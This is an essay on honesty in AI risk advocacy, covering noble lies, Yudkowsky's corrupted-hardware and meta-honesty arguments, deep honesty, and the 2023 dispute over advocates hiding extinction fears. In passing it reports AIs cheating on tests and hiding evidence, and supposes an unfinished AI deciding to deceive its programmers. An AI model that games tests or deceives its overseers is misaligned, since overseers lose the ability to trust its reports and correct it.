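# Honesty in AI risk advocacy: the case against noble lies and manipulation

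## Why a good cause is said not to justify a lie

AI risk advocacy is public or political work to persuade people that advanced artificial intelligence endangers humanity and that they must do something about it. Much of it grew out of the rationalist community, a loose network that formed in the late 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where people studied how human reasoning goes wrong. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects that machines much smarter than people would kill everyone. Many people dispute this. A Lawfare reviewer judged the thesis of his recent book with Nate Soares unproven because it depends on three open questions.

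Advocates differ on the remedy. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky proposes a law against advancing AI capabilities, backed by a treaty. Governments would gather the specialized chips that large AIs need into a limited number of datacenters and allow their use only under international supervision.

Someone who believes all this and cannot get a legislator to listen may be tempted to inflate a probability or invent a near-miss. The lie might win a vote that a careful argument would lose, and they believe everyone's life depends on that vote. Yudkowsky argued against such lies in 2008, long before there was a campaign to apply his argument to, but the case for lying in a good cause is much older.

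### The noble lie and its defenders

A noble lie is a falsehood told to people for their own good or for the good of society. The phrase comes from Plato's *Republic*, book III, where Socrates looks for "just one royal lie" that might deceive the rulers themselves, if possible, and at any rate the rest of the city. Citizens are to believe that they were born from the earth as gold, silver or bronze, and that justice means doing the work that suits their metal. Plato allows only rulers to tell such a lie. According to *The Noble Lie*, a Chapman University edition of the passage, this is because rulers in the ideal city are philosophers and therefore love the truth.

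The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reached a similar conclusion from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he begins with an easy case, in which a voter in a secret ballot lies in answer to a prying question about their vote. The lie misleads someone who had no business asking, and if it makes people distrust all such answers, that helps keep votes secret. Anyone in the voter's position could do the same, so the case only makes the rule about lying more specific.

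Sidgwick found it harder to judge a person who breaks a rule while hoping that others will keep it, and he could not show that such a person is always wrong. He thought an act might be right if done in secret but wrong if done openly, and that it might be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. He concluded that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret." Philosophers call this esoteric morality.

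Sidgwick hedged the doctrine heavily, with qualifications that apply particularly to lying. Celibacy can be harmless as an exception because people still feel the urge to marry when they learn that celibacy is allowed, but he thought the feeling against lying would fade once people generally accepted that they could lie if they liked. He also expected concealment to damage a person's own habits of truthfulness, and he judged that a conscientious person could very rarely be confident of doing no harm on the whole.

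De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend the doctrine in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their results must accept it. In their hardest case, a surgeon could let one patient die on the table without arousing suspicion and use the organs to save four others. They say that killing the patient would be right if secrecy were perfect. *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), the Polish version of the paper, qualifies this at length, arguing that real surgeons lack that kind of foreknowledge and that telling them such killings can be justified would feed a professional tendency to arrogance. The two philosophers therefore support an absolute ban in practice, and would probably give the same advice in private.

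De Lazari-Radek and Singer give a milder example, closer to politics. They suggest that asking people to give away everything they can spare may put them off, and that asking for 10% of income may raise more money. *Singer and the Noble Lie*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, concluded that Singer's own public moderation about charity was feigned. Singer later told the podcaster Joe Walker that promoting the 10% figure would indeed be esoteric morality if it raised more. He added that he had not endorsed that figure in recent years and would give his full view to anyone who pressed him. Caplan reprinted the interview as *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*. When Walker asked for a noble lie that had worked, Singer could not think of one offhand, and instead cited the case for invading Iraq as one that went badly wrong. Walker had already noted that successful noble lies stay hidden, so a shortage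 of known successes proves little. Caplan's reaction may be better evidence, because listeners start to discount what a speaker sincerely says once the speaker has defended useful concealment in print.

The philosopher Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", the morality of colonial officials who make simple rules for the people they govern and exempt themselves. Singer answers that one can keep the reasoning without the colonial contempt. That may be right, but whoever applies the reasoning must still be able to tell when an exception is justified and when it is merely convenient.

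### Corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky denies that human beings can reliably do that. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) argues that people evolved to believe they do certain things for the good of the group, while other adaptations turn those same acts to their own benefit. The standard example is a revolutionary who sincerely despises a corrupt regime, overthrows it, and then behaves like it without having planned to. The pattern persists because ancestors who followed it left more descendants. Yudkowsky calls a brain built this way "corrupted hardware".

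The second step is that if a brain would produce the feeling "it is right for me to seize power" whether or not seizing power would help anyone, the feeling is weak evidence that it would. The person who has the feeling also takes it for a plain fact about the situation rather than a feeling.

Yudkowsky concludes that there should be a fixed rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He considered the softer wording "even when it *seems* to benefit the tribe" but saw a loophole, since the would-be ruler will reply that in this case the benefit is real.

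Yudkowsky calls this consequentialism "at one meta-level up," though it sounds like deontology, the family of views on which some acts are wrong whatever their results. A person judges the habit of deciding case by case, finds that it has terrible results when humans follow it, and gives it up for that reason. He also imagines minds with the opposite defect, which overestimate the harm that their self-interested acts do to others. Such minds would need the reverse rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

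The same reasoning explains why Yudkowsky exempts machines. A society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates (ones that come true as often as the AIs expect) would not need the patch, and he would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI sacrificed one person to save five. Commenters on the essay were less sure. One pointed out that corruptible humans would write the code, and another that competition among AIs might reward corrupt behavior however it arose. The exemption also covers only a hypothetical machine, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2026 that current AIs sometimes cheat on tests and then hide the evidence.

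That essay's examples are murder, theft and the seizure of power. Yudkowsky discussed lying a few days later, in a follow-up on what he called ethical injunctions, which are rules against doing something "even when it's the right thing to do." People had been telling him to lie about the coming of smarter-than-human machines to win supporters. He replied that they had missed most of the risks. He argued that a liar has to protect each lie from every truth that could expose it, and then from the methods people use to find truths. Lies also resemble bets that win a little many times and then lose catastrophically, for reasons the liar had not accounted for.

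Yudkowsky argues that adding these risks to the calculation does not make it safe to lie when the result still favors lying, because the same faulty brain would perform the revised calculation. He compares this to an unfinished AI that concludes it ought to deceive its programmers. The programmers would see that conclusion as a sign of malfunction and would want the AI to shut down without another chance to reconsider. He had also noticed that people who revise their ethics nearly always make them more lenient. A person may still question whether a rule is sound, but should not start doing so when tempted to break it.

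Yudkowsky stopped short of an absolute rule. In the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear program. They told a watchman they were fleeing the Gestapo, accepted his help, and left without warning him of the bomb. Eighteen people died. He wrote that he could not say a word against what the saboteurs did.

### A worked example, and the objection from enormous stakes

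To test the argument with invented numbers, suppose an advocate is tempted to tell 1,000 lies over a career, of which 50 would help and 950 would do harm. The advocate, whose judgment is decent but biased, approves 45 of the helpful lies and 190 of the harmful ones, so 19% of the 235 approved lies help. If each helpful lie gains 10 units and each harmful one loses 5, the career total is 450 minus 950, or −500. An advocate who never lies does better, with a score of zero. A perfectly calibrated judge would approve only the 50 helpful lies and score +500, which illustrates the exemption for machines.

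If the gain from a helpful lie rises to 25 and everything else stays the same, the total becomes 1,125 minus 950, or +175, and the biased advocate should lie. The main objection to the rule is that when the survival of humanity is at stake, the gain from the rare good lie may be large enough to outweigh the harm from all the mistakes. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked about this, and put the number of lives at stake at 3^^^^3, a figure far too large to write out. Another replied that such high stakes make it even more important not to trust a faulty sense of what will work.

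That reply could mean that mistakes do more harm when the stakes are higher, or that people are then more easily tempted. The table shows what follows from each reading.

| Assumption | Gain per helpful lie | Loss per harmful lie | Harmful lies approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5 | 190 | −500 |
| Larger prize | 25 | 5 | 190 | +175 |
| Larger prize, costlier mistakes | 25 | 12.5 | 190 | −1,250 |
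| Larger prize, stronger temptation | 25 | 5 | 250 | −125 |

The point about temptation is not enough to justify the rule. Only 950 of the 1,000 lies are harmful, so if a helpful lie gains more than nineteen times what a harmful one loses, even an advocate who told all of them would do more good than harm. The reply that higher stakes also make mistakes more harmful is stronger. When an AI risk advocate gets caught in a lie, much of the damage falls on the effort to prevent extinction, because legislators stop listening. Let *V* be the value of human survival, *p* the amount by which a helpful lie raises its probability, and *q* the amount by which a harmful lie lowers it. The career total is then 45*pV* − 190*qV*. *V* multiplies both terms, so its size cannot change the sign. Lying does more good than harm only if *p* is more than about 4.2 times *q*, which depends on how persuasion and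 exposure work rather than on the size of the catastrophe.

The objection still has some force for the deepest pessimists. A person who puts the chance of survival at 2% thinks a disastrous lie can lower it by at most two percentage points, while a successful one might raise it by many more. But the 2% estimate comes from the same suspect human judgment, and a person who wants permission to lie has a motive to keep it low. I don't think this refutes the objection, since some situations really are desperate, as the one on the ferry was.

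### FTX, and a complaint about a phrase

The rule was tested publicly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and shares many members with the rationalist community. Within days of the collapse, people on the movement's forum were linking to Yudkowsky's essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. One post that linked to it, dated 10 November, said in its title that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable. Other posts linking to it that week included a list of questions and answers about FTX and a post asking how the movement could have avoided the disaster. The essay was relevant because Yudkowsky had written in it that he did not go around "stealing from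 banks to fund my altruistic projects."

FTX is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because a founder who deceived himself about his altruism would have caused much the same damage as one who simply wanted the money. The case does show how far the damage from one person's fraud can spread to a cause, which is the quantity *q* above.

Effective altruists often criticize lying for a good cause as naive consequentialism. The EA Forum's entry *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* defines the term as either trying at every moment to do whatever act has the best results or counting only the direct and visible results. In October 2025, a LessWrong contributor complained in *"Naive Consequentialism" as a Thought-Terminating cliche* that people had come to use the phrase to dismiss arguments without addressing them.

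The contributor disputes Yudkowsky's first premise, arguing that people have biases against breaking rules as well as biases in favor of it. The contributor imagines an advocate who fears extinction and hears a convincing case that the best way to slow AI is to publish alarming articles about its water and electricity use, arguments the advocate finds silly. Writing the articles would bring him no power and would wreck his picture of himself as an honest thinker. The contributor argues that the stronger bias in this case is against lying.

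This is a good objection to the claim that people always lean toward rule-breaking. In the invented example, a reluctant advocate might approve only 20 helpful lies and 19 harmful ones, for a total of +105 with the original gains and losses. But the example assumes an advocate with less self-interest than most. A misleading article can bring people who run campaigns donations, attention and victories over rivals, and they may not notice that these rewards influence them. The risk of exposure also remains, whichever way the writer is biased.

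Scott Alexander's defense of fixed rules depends less on anyone's motives. In *What Deontological Bars?*, he observes that far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are. If a rule made an exception for brilliant forecasters, people who wrongly believed they qualified would use it too, so the only stable arrangement is for the real ones to follow the rule as well. Alexander also considers when other people's violations of a norm free someone from following it, and settles on cases where keeping the rule would mean losing to an enemy who breaks it. Posting misinformation on his own blog fails that test, because other bloggers' falsehoods do not doom him to lose. He admits that he cannot say how much losing would be enough, and an advocate who believes that losing means extinction will challenge him on that point.

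Yudkowsky published his recent essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In it he argues against violence on practical grounds. A ban has to hold everywhere, so an attack on one executive or company would leave the danger in place and turn the public against the cause. He compares such attacks to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. He does not mention corrupted hardware or a general rule against lying, so the essay does not settle whether a good cause can justify a lie. According to a commenter, when people on Twitter asked whether terrorism would be acceptable if it worked, Yudkowsky denied having said so and linked to the 2008 essay.

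The practical argument is harder to apply to lies. A firebomb cannot produce a treaty, but a convincing lie might help produce one by frightening the governments that would have to sign it. Yudkowsky says in the 2026 essay that he prefers to state plainly that a treaty might need to be enforced by airstrike, partly because countries that misread a threat can stumble into war. That is a reason to be candid about one policy, but an advocate who wants a general rule against lying to save the world still has to rely on the 2008 argument.

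## What counts as lying, misleading or manipulating

In *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, Fullinwider paraphrases the definition of a lie from Bok's 1978 book *Lying*: a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive someone. People can also deceive without lying. Fullinwider imagines a doctor who has seen early signs that a patient's prognosis is bad, but who walks into the hospital room looking cheerful and says, accurately, that the test results will arrive tomorrow.

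### Five drafts of a leaflet

Suppose an advocate privately puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% and is writing a leaflet in support of a treaty. An honest draft would give that figure, mention that other people's estimates vary widely, and explain the reasoning. The advocate fears that 10% will not move anyone, so tries five other drafts.

The first contains a literal falsehood: "I put the risk at 50%."

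Another contains the exaggeration "AI is going to kill your children." The advocate does fear this, but presents a one-in-ten chance as a certainty. The line may not harm readers who take it as a slogan, but those who take it as a forecast end up further from the advocate's real view than if they had read the 50% figure.

A misleading truth is literally accurate but predictably leaves the audience with a false belief. For example, an advocate quotes a real researcher who puts the risk at 90% without mentioning that they disagree, so readers assume the advocate shares that estimate.

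An omission leaves out something readers would want to know. The advocate writes that AI could kill everyone but gives no probability, so one reader guesses 1% and another 80%. Advocates can also leave out extinction altogether, which some of their colleagues consider dishonest. The quotation also misleads by omission, since printing the advocate's own estimate of 10% beside it would correct the impression.

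Manipulation is influencing a person by exploiting or bypassing their judgment instead of giving them reasons. In the last draft, the advocate prints the true 10% figure over a photograph of a child's coffin and tells parents that anyone who loves their children will sign tonight. Nothing in the draft is false, but the photograph and the deadline would work about as well if the risk were one in ten thousand, so they give parents no reason to believe that it is one in ten.

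### The wizard's code

Yudkowsky discusses two codes of honesty in *Meta-Honesty* (2018). He grew up with the simpler one, the wizard's code, which he takes from Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*. Her wizards may withhold the truth or tell it subtly, but what they say is true. The code forbids saying something the speaker believes is literally false if listeners will probably go on thinking the speaker believes it, so it allows jokes and quotations.

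Yudkowsky claims three advantages for the code. Someone who visibly keeps it is easier to believe, because lying would mean breaking a serious commitment. He admits that this might be "only a fond wish". The code also trains people to notice their own half-truths, because they have to check whether each sentence is true. Finally, he thinks it is good for the soul, or at least for his.

Yudkowsky has never urged his code on anyone else, because keeping it takes verbal skill. A person who feels terrible and is asked "How are you?" must quickly find a true and unremarkable answer, such as "Getting along." Yudkowsky notes that he had an unusually high verbal SAT score and does not depend on conventional people for his living. In a campaign, a practiced press officer could use the same skill to mislead people without breaking the code, while a tired volunteer might break it by accident.

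He would also break it himself by lying to the Gestapo if they asked whether he was hiding Jews in his attic. He thinks extremely honest people agree that such a lie is acceptable.

Saying "I can neither confirm nor deny that", which Yudkowsky calls Glomarization, can avoid such a lie on narrow subjects, such as whether a submarine carries nuclear weapons, because people expect the same refusal every time. It does not work for a question like "What were you doing last night?" Someone who refuses to answer only after hiding a fugitive from the Gestapo gives the secret away. Refusing on ordinary nights as well would not stop the Gestapo from searching the attic, and a person who refused to discuss everything they might one day need to hide could hardly answer any questions.

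### Meta-honesty

Yudkowsky's replacement begins with a rule for ordinary conduct: "Be at least as honest as an unusually honest person." The second part applies when people ask someone in what circumstances they would lie. That person should answer frankly and accurately, and must never claim that they would tell the truth in a situation where they would lie.

They may still refuse to answer. A Gestapo officer who asks "Would you lie about hiding Jews?" is trying to find out whether the person is hiding Jews, so people should decline to answer or ask for a more general question, whether or not they are hiding anyone. If the questioner keeps pressing after the person clearly says that the conversation has broken down, the person may then lie.

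The third part is a test to apply before telling any lie. The speaker asks whether they would publicly defend the situation as one in which even an unusually honest person should lie, and whether they would defend it to someone who had never heard of meta-honesty.

Suppose a friend who knows when Yudkowsky would lie asks what he did last night, and he says he stayed at home. The friend can conclude that he was not at the cinema, because he would not lie about that, but he might have been hiding a marijuana seller from federal agents.

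Yudkowsky also considered a harder case, asking himself whether he would lie if he had robbed a bank during a brief psychotic episode and nobody knew. He answered that he would try to stay technically truthful but might conceal what happened to save his work. He would still tell people who relied on his stability, and he would not keep up a lie once others were openly asking. He was visibly uneasy about this answer. An advocate who hides something for the sake of the cause reasons in much the same way.

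He warned in capital letters that meta-honesty does not make it acceptable to lie as long as you are honest about when you would lie. "It's not an escape hatch," he added. He feared that people ignore any rule with admitted exceptions, which is why societies proclaim "Don't kill" as absolute and avoid discussing soldiers at the same time.

Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, gives some reason to think the fear was justified. Pace valued the idea, but at first he thought the essay was proposing exactly what it denies in capitals, and he and his friends needed several readings to understand it. He concluded that it was not ready to become a community rule, because people who use the word without agreeing on its meaning will mistake confusion for bad faith, and accusations of dishonesty escalate quickly. He predicted that if someone announced "I'm not honest, but I'm meta-honest", most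 people in the room would decide that honesty had become optional.

The best evidence from practice is one person's account, *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* (GradientDissenter, 2025), which describes trying to follow the code strictly. The main benefit was that the writer noticed habitual lies, such as invented excuses for lateness, and told fewer of them. Almost nobody asked when the writer would lie, except as a party game. On about four occasions, someone clearly gave the writer's word more weight because of the policy. The writer would have paid less than a thousand dollars for all the known benefits, found the policy of little use outside a circle in the San Francisco Bay Area, and does not recommend it to most people.

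GradientDissenter also found that people doubted whether the writer was competent or well informed, but seldom doubted the writer's honesty. AI risk advocates may well have the same problem, since a legislator can think they are sincere but wrong.

### Announcing the exception in advance

Meta-honesty would require an advocate who plans to exaggerate to admit it when asked. But an advocate who says "I would exaggerate to pass a treaty" might not be believed afterwards, because the exception covers exactly the claims they make to legislators. Saying "I would lie to the Gestapo" doesn't reduce an advocate's credibility about AI, because that exception has nothing to do with AI.

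A claim is less informative when listeners know the advocate might be exaggerating. Suppose a legislator thinks an advocate is equally likely to believe in a 10% risk or a 50% risk, and the advocate says 50%. If the legislator knows that the advocate never exaggerates, they can conclude that the advocate believes 50%. If the advocate has announced that they always exaggerate to support the treaty, the legislator learns nothing, because the advocate would have said 50% in either case. If the advocate would exaggerate only half the time when they believe 10%, the chance that they believe 50% is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or two in three. The announcement also hurts an advocate who really believes 50%, because nobody can tell them apart from the exaggerators.

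The exception is therefore useful only while it stays hidden. Sidgwick might have accepted that secrecy, but under meta-honesty, lying about the exception is the one unforgivable act.

There is some evidence that people who think lying is sometimes okay benefit from hiding that view. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants. In the first, 1,021 people read an interview with an invented candidate from their own party, who said either that it is never okay for a politician to lie or that it is sometimes okay. They then learned that he had lied about his campaign funding. Participants thought the candidate was more hypocritical when he had said lying is never okay, but they also thought he was more moral and were more willing to vote for him. In later studies, even people who privately believed that lying is sometimes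 okay rated others lower for admitting that they believed it too.

This is awkward for anyone who hopes that candor about exceptions will earn trust, because an advocate could apparently do better by professing absolute honesty and then breaking the promise, even after getting caught once. But someone who says lying is "sometimes" okay gives voters no idea which statements to rely on, whereas a meta-honest speaker would name the exceptions. Huppert and colleagues found that people who said lying is "rarely" okay, a view closer to Yudkowsky's, faced a smaller penalty.

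Bok proposed an older publicity test. As Fullinwider describes it, a person tempted to lie first looks for truthful alternatives and considers how the lie would affect the general practice of telling the truth. They then consult other people, including "persons of all allegiances", and go ahead only if a reasonable public would accept the lie. If they can't consult anyone, they have to imagine the answers. Bok's reason, which resembles the argument from corrupted hardware, is that liars easily persuade themselves that the cause is good, while their victims rarely agree.

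Yudkowsky's test requires only that the liar be willing to defend the lie, and a fanatic might defend anything. Bok's is harder to pass because other people must accept the defense. The advocate would have to defend the 50% figure to an opponent of regulation and to a legislator about to vote on it, and the legislator would surely want the real number. Bok's test is hard to apply in practice because consulting people honestly about a lie tends to expose it, so most liars will instead imagine a public that agrees with them.

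A noble lie is almost by definition paternalistic, meaning that the liar assumes they know what is good for the listener. Research on paternalistic lies suggests how the legislator would react. According to Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, people told such lies tend to doubt the liar's intentions, feel that the liar has violated their autonomy, or think that the liar has misjudged what they want.

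### Deceiving with true sentences

In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), Zack Davis thinks the discussion wrongly concentrates on outright lies. Davis could not remember last telling an unambiguous lie, because people who want to deceive rarely need one. A statement can be "literally true" as the audience will understand it or only on some possible reading, and the second standard is easy to meet.

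Davis borrows an example from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government institute wants to discredit a new alloy that has passed every test. Davis imagines a young scientist drafting the institute's statement and checking each sentence against the wizard's code. The scientist writes that it "may be possible" for a fissure to appear after heavy use, and that an unknown molecular reaction "cannot be entirely discounted". Every sentence passes the check, but the public concludes that the metal is dangerous. The advocate with the leaflet could likewise write that nobody can rule out extinction next year, which is true at any probability above zero.

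The code against lying may even make people better at deceiving without lying. Davis compares it to patching a badly designed AI that makes people happy by giving them heroin. If heroin is banned, the AI switches to cocaine. Likewise, a person who still wants to deceive but may not lie will switch to the nearest method the rule permits, and will feel honest while doing so.

Davis concedes that someone limited to selective truths can do less damage than someone free to invent facts, and offers no better theory. The objection is strong against the wizard's code but weaker against meta-honesty, because an unusually honest person would not write the institute's statement. But Yudkowsky gives very detailed rules about lies, and mostly leaves readers to judge what such a person would do about misleading truths.

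Yudkowsky wondered whether his own preference for silence was "just letting me feel ethical". He quoted the abstract of *The surprising costs of silence*, which reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants. Speakers often thought omitting information was more ethical than telling a prosocial lie, which *Are liars ethical* (2014) defines as a false statement meant to mislead and benefit the listener. Listeners often thought the opposite. Speakers paid more attention to their own guilt, and listeners to whether the deception helped or harmed them.

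These results lend little support to noble lies. The behavioral scientist Emma Levine says that a lie that truly helps someone can increase their trust in the liar's goodwill, but that any lie makes them less likely to believe what the liar says. Advocates need people to believe what they say. Speakers also have options besides silence and lying. On Hidden Brain's *When Its Okay to Lie*, Levine suggested that a medical technician could tell a worried patient that the kidney does not look as expected and that a trusted physician will explain more.

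People also seem to distrust speakers who weigh the consequences before deciding whether to be truthful. In *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, Jensen, Levine and colleagues (2023) told 240 participants about someone who had to report a coin flip, knowing that the report would gain or cost a partner a dollar. Some participants learned that this person had simply told the truth, and others that the person had first asked which report would help the partner. All of them then received advice from the person on how much money was in a jar. On average, they moved 68% of the way toward the advice of the person who had simply told the truth, and 52% of the way toward that of the person who had asked first. They also rated the former as slightly more moral (4.37 against 4.06 out of 7). The stakes were tiny, but an advocate who tests how people will react to a number before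 deciding whether to report it accurately is doing something similar.

### Deep honesty

In May 2024, three anonymous writers proposed a more demanding ideal, which they called deep honesty. A deeply honest person explains what they believe and leaves the listener to decide how to respond. Someone who never says anything false but picks true statements for their effect is only shallowly honest. One of their examples is searching for the message that makes audiences most worried about AI risk, instead of the one that best explains the speaker's concerns.

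The table applies the three codes to the leaflet.

| Draft | Wizard's code | Meta-honesty | Deep honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I put the risk at 50%" | No | No | No |
| "AI is going to kill your children" | Only if readers take it as a slogan | Only if readers take it as a slogan | No |
| A real quotation of 90%, with nothing added | Yes | Probably not, since an unusually honest person would add the 10% | No |
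| "AI could kill everyone", with no estimate | Yes | Yes | Only if the advocate is not hiding the number for effect |
| The true 10%, with the coffin and the deadline | Yes | Unclear, since nothing in it is false | No |

The practical case for deep honesty is that capable people are especially good at noticing a disingenuous sales pitch but have almost no reason to mention it, so they walk away and the campaigner never learns why. This is plausible but hard to check, because a campaign that fooled everyone would also get no complaints. Another argument is that deeply honest speakers benefit from what their listeners know. For example, an official who hears an advocate's real doubts about a treaty may see how to fix it.

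Deep honesty does not require people to disclose everything, and the writers advise against practicing it all the time or with those who would twist their words. They also allow simplification, preferably if the speaker says they are simplifying. Deep honesty is harder to practice in advocacy, because an advocate wants people to support a particular policy, and deep honesty means explaining your beliefs instead of steering your audience. An advocate can come close by stating the goal openly and giving the real reasons for it, including the 10% and the doubts about it. A leaflet written this way may win fewer signatures than the one with the coffin.

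## Whether it is dishonest to leave out one's real fears

Some people in AI policy fear that AI will kill everyone, but talk to politicians about milder dangers. Eli Tyre spoke to a number of people in AI policy in 2023 while helping to evaluate grants, and described a typical case. An advocate calls for regulation of the most advanced AI because someone could use it to design biological weapons. The advocate believes this, but worries more about AI taking over, and doesn't mention that fear because it sounds extreme and would make them less credible.

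Tyre was responding to an essay by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who call this kind of silence lying. Both worked at the AI company Conjecture and wanted to stop the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

### The case against silence

Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, describe reasoning they had heard from many people who worry about AI. These people said that stopping AGI would be best but won't happen, so they ask for something feasible. They thought that asking for more would put them outside the Overton window, the range of views people can voice in politics without losing credibility, and that politicians would then ignore the feasible request too. So they choose their words tactically while avoiding outright lies.

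The wizard's code permits leaving out one's real fears, but Leahy and Alfour say that hiding a belief is lying whenever it predictably leads people to believe something false, whatever the speaker intends.

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its AIs become more dangerous, and to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. They claimed that many people praised these policies loudly while privately thinking all AGI progress should stop. As a result, they said, they kept hearing that they were a minority even among safety experts, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

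In this way, one person's silence makes it harder for the next person to speak. Joe Collman made the same point in a comment that *AI #35*, a 2023 newsletter, quotes with approval. He said a stop is much less likely if most people with influence don't know that experts consider it ideal. Tyre thought a warning of a 10% chance of extinction would sound much less strange from 50 people at well-known institutions than from Yudkowsky alone. Each of the 50 may be right that speaking alone would hurt them, even if they would all do better by speaking together. This part of the argument holds even if everyone involved means well.

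Leahy and Alfour also accuse silent advocates of lying for personal gain, because staying respectable brings them influence. Collman objected that people can benefit from an act without doing it for the benefit. Alfour replied that making money is a personal gain whatever someone plans to do with it. Collman answered that if the first step on the path most likely to save the world happened to earn him a million dollars, taking that step would not prove that he wanted the money. Collman is right about conscious motives, but the argument from corrupted hardware does not depend on them. Someone whose silence brings them influence has a reason to distrust their own conclusion that silence is best. Another commenter suggested that people should be especially confident before doing something that is normally wrong and happens to benefit them.

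Alfour's follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, defines a lie as "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This covers omissions and even accidents. He applies it to a colleague who missed five self-imposed deadlines in a row and promised each time that the next one was certain. He accepts that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is, or to a prying public about whether one is gay.

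Commenters found the definition too broad. One asked Alfour for his five most controversial political opinions, since under it, keeping them to himself would be a lie of omission. Another knew confidential facts that shaped his beliefs and could not see how to answer some questions honestly without revealing them. A third asked who has to be able to predict the error, arguing that listeners who could predict it would correct for it, and that if the speaker had to predict it, nobody could lie by accident.

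Daniel Filan suggested a better limit, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect speakers to tell them what is relevant to the conversation. By that standard, an omission misleads people when they would expect to hear the missing fact. Filan takes an iron supplement once a week, and people who don't hear about it will assume he doesn't, but he isn't lying to them, since nobody expects him to mention it. A senator who asks an expert what is dangerous about AI, however, expects to hear about the danger that worries the expert most.

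### Whether the accused held the belief

Leahy and Alfour wrote that many people in AI safety believe that a saner world would already have stopped all AGI progress, and that there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies unless it stops. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who was friendly with many of the groups they criticized, replied that most of those people don't believe this, because they think other policies could bring the risk below 10%. He gave his own estimates but said he had not considered them carefully.

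| Scenario | Risk of doom | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No further assumption | 35% | – |
| An executive order in 2024 pauses scaling (the training of ever larger models) | 25% | 10 points |
| A good regulatory agency, set up by law in 2024, enforces something like responsible scaling policies | 5% | 30 points |
| All countries stop AI progress for ten years or more, starting with chips | 3% | 32 points |

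The last two figures partly reflect that a world able to agree on a full halt would probably be handling other things well too.

Someone with these estimates can honestly campaign for regulation. If a campaign for the agency had a 10% chance of success and a campaign for the worldwide halt had a 1% chance, the first would reduce the risk by 3 percentage points on average and the second by about 0.3. But the estimates also imply that a full halt would be best, and Leahy and Alfour want people to say so. Greenblatt agreed that describing the ideal policy is good, though he didn't think anyone should punish people who don't. The two sides therefore disagreed less about what to say than the word "lying" suggests.

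Several people objected to that word. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Leahy and Alfour's post said that "mislead" would have been fairer, and compared the accused to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it might pass. That is honest unless the campaigner hides the preference for $20. Greenblatt similarly compared them to people who campaign for partial cuts in nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better. His comparison is weaker for AI, as he partly admitted, because everyone knows peace would be better, while few legislators know that the expert in front of them would like AI research to stop.

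Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought people should say clearly that AI could be catastrophic. He did not want them to call for a general pause, which he considered bad policy, though he said he would press a magic button to stop AGI progress for 50 years. In his view, scientists helped the climate cause by saying that climate change is real, while pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy hurt it. An advocate can owe politicians an honest account of the danger without having to endorse a particular policy, and some advocates may not have one to endorse. Seth Herd said that most serious safety people he heard from thought AI should be shut down but didn't know what to ask for, because they also thought that trying and failing could make extinction more likely.

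Leahy and Alfour accused one person by name, saying that the "loudest silence" came from Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop responsible scaling policies. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views, and that he often said risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly. He linked to his post from the week before, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, where he had written that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation. He had also written that a global, long-lasting and enforced pause would reduce the risk significantly further, but would have serious drawbacks and was unlikely without clearer evidence of danger.

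Three days after the accusation, Holden Karnofsky, who had also promoted the policies, published *We're Not Ready*. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him. The accusation against Christiano was therefore wrong. But both men wrote their posts because people had asked them where they stood, which suggests their views had been hard to find.

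Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, argued that nobody should accuse an opponent of bad faith without very strong evidence, because after such an accusation the two sides can no longer take each other's words at face value. He also described a truck that an anonymous group called ControlAI had sent around Parliament Square in London. It showed a video of Christiano putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%, and carried a message attacking responsible scaling on the back. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the quotations were accurate but worried that they would mislead viewers into assuming Christiano agreed with the rest of the campaign. ControlAI later named its director, who also worked at Conjecture, on its website.

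### Keeping quiet and denying it when asked

Tyre did not think the advocates who talk only about bioweapons were lying, because people in politics routinely keep many of their opinions to themselves. But he would call it a lie if, when asked directly about an AI takeover, they implied that the risk was lower than they believed. He guessed that many of them would do that, though he had no specific evidence.

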